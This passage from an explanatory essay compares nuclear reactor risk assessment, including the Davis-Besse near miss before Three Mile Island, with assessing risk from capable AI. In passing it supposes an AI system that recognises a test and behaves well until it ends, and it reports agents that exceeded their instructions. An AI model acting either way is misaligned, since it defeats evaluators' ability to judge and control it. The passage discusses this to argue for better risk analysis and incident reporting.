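Nuclear engineers already knew most of the ways a reactor could fail. They also knew that a reactor threatens the public mainly when its fuel overheats and radioactive material escapes, so an analyst could start from that outcome and work backwards to find the causes of nearly every serious accident. A very capable AI system has no single equivalent outcome, so a similar analysis could cover many routes to disaster and still miss the one that occurs.

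Risk assessment also needs failure rates. By 1979, dozens of American reactors were running with broadly similar pumps and valves, and engineers could count how often they failed. AI developers release new models every few months, and a rate measured on one may not hold for the next. No AI catastrophe has occurred against which to check the final risk estimate, though reactor engineers had no large pipe breaks to check theirs against either.

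Brown and Cox argued that probabilities based on chance can mislead when an opponent, such as a terrorist, studies the defences first. Unlike a faulty valve, such an opponent can choose to act when it would do the most harm. The same objection applies to people misusing AI, and perhaps more strongly to an AI system that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

Reactor operators could learn from near misses at other plants, and AI companies could do the same. In September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut the emergency cooling too soon. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. AI developers have already had many small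 incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions. But Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law with the EU AI Act that found no duty to report near misses, and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report.
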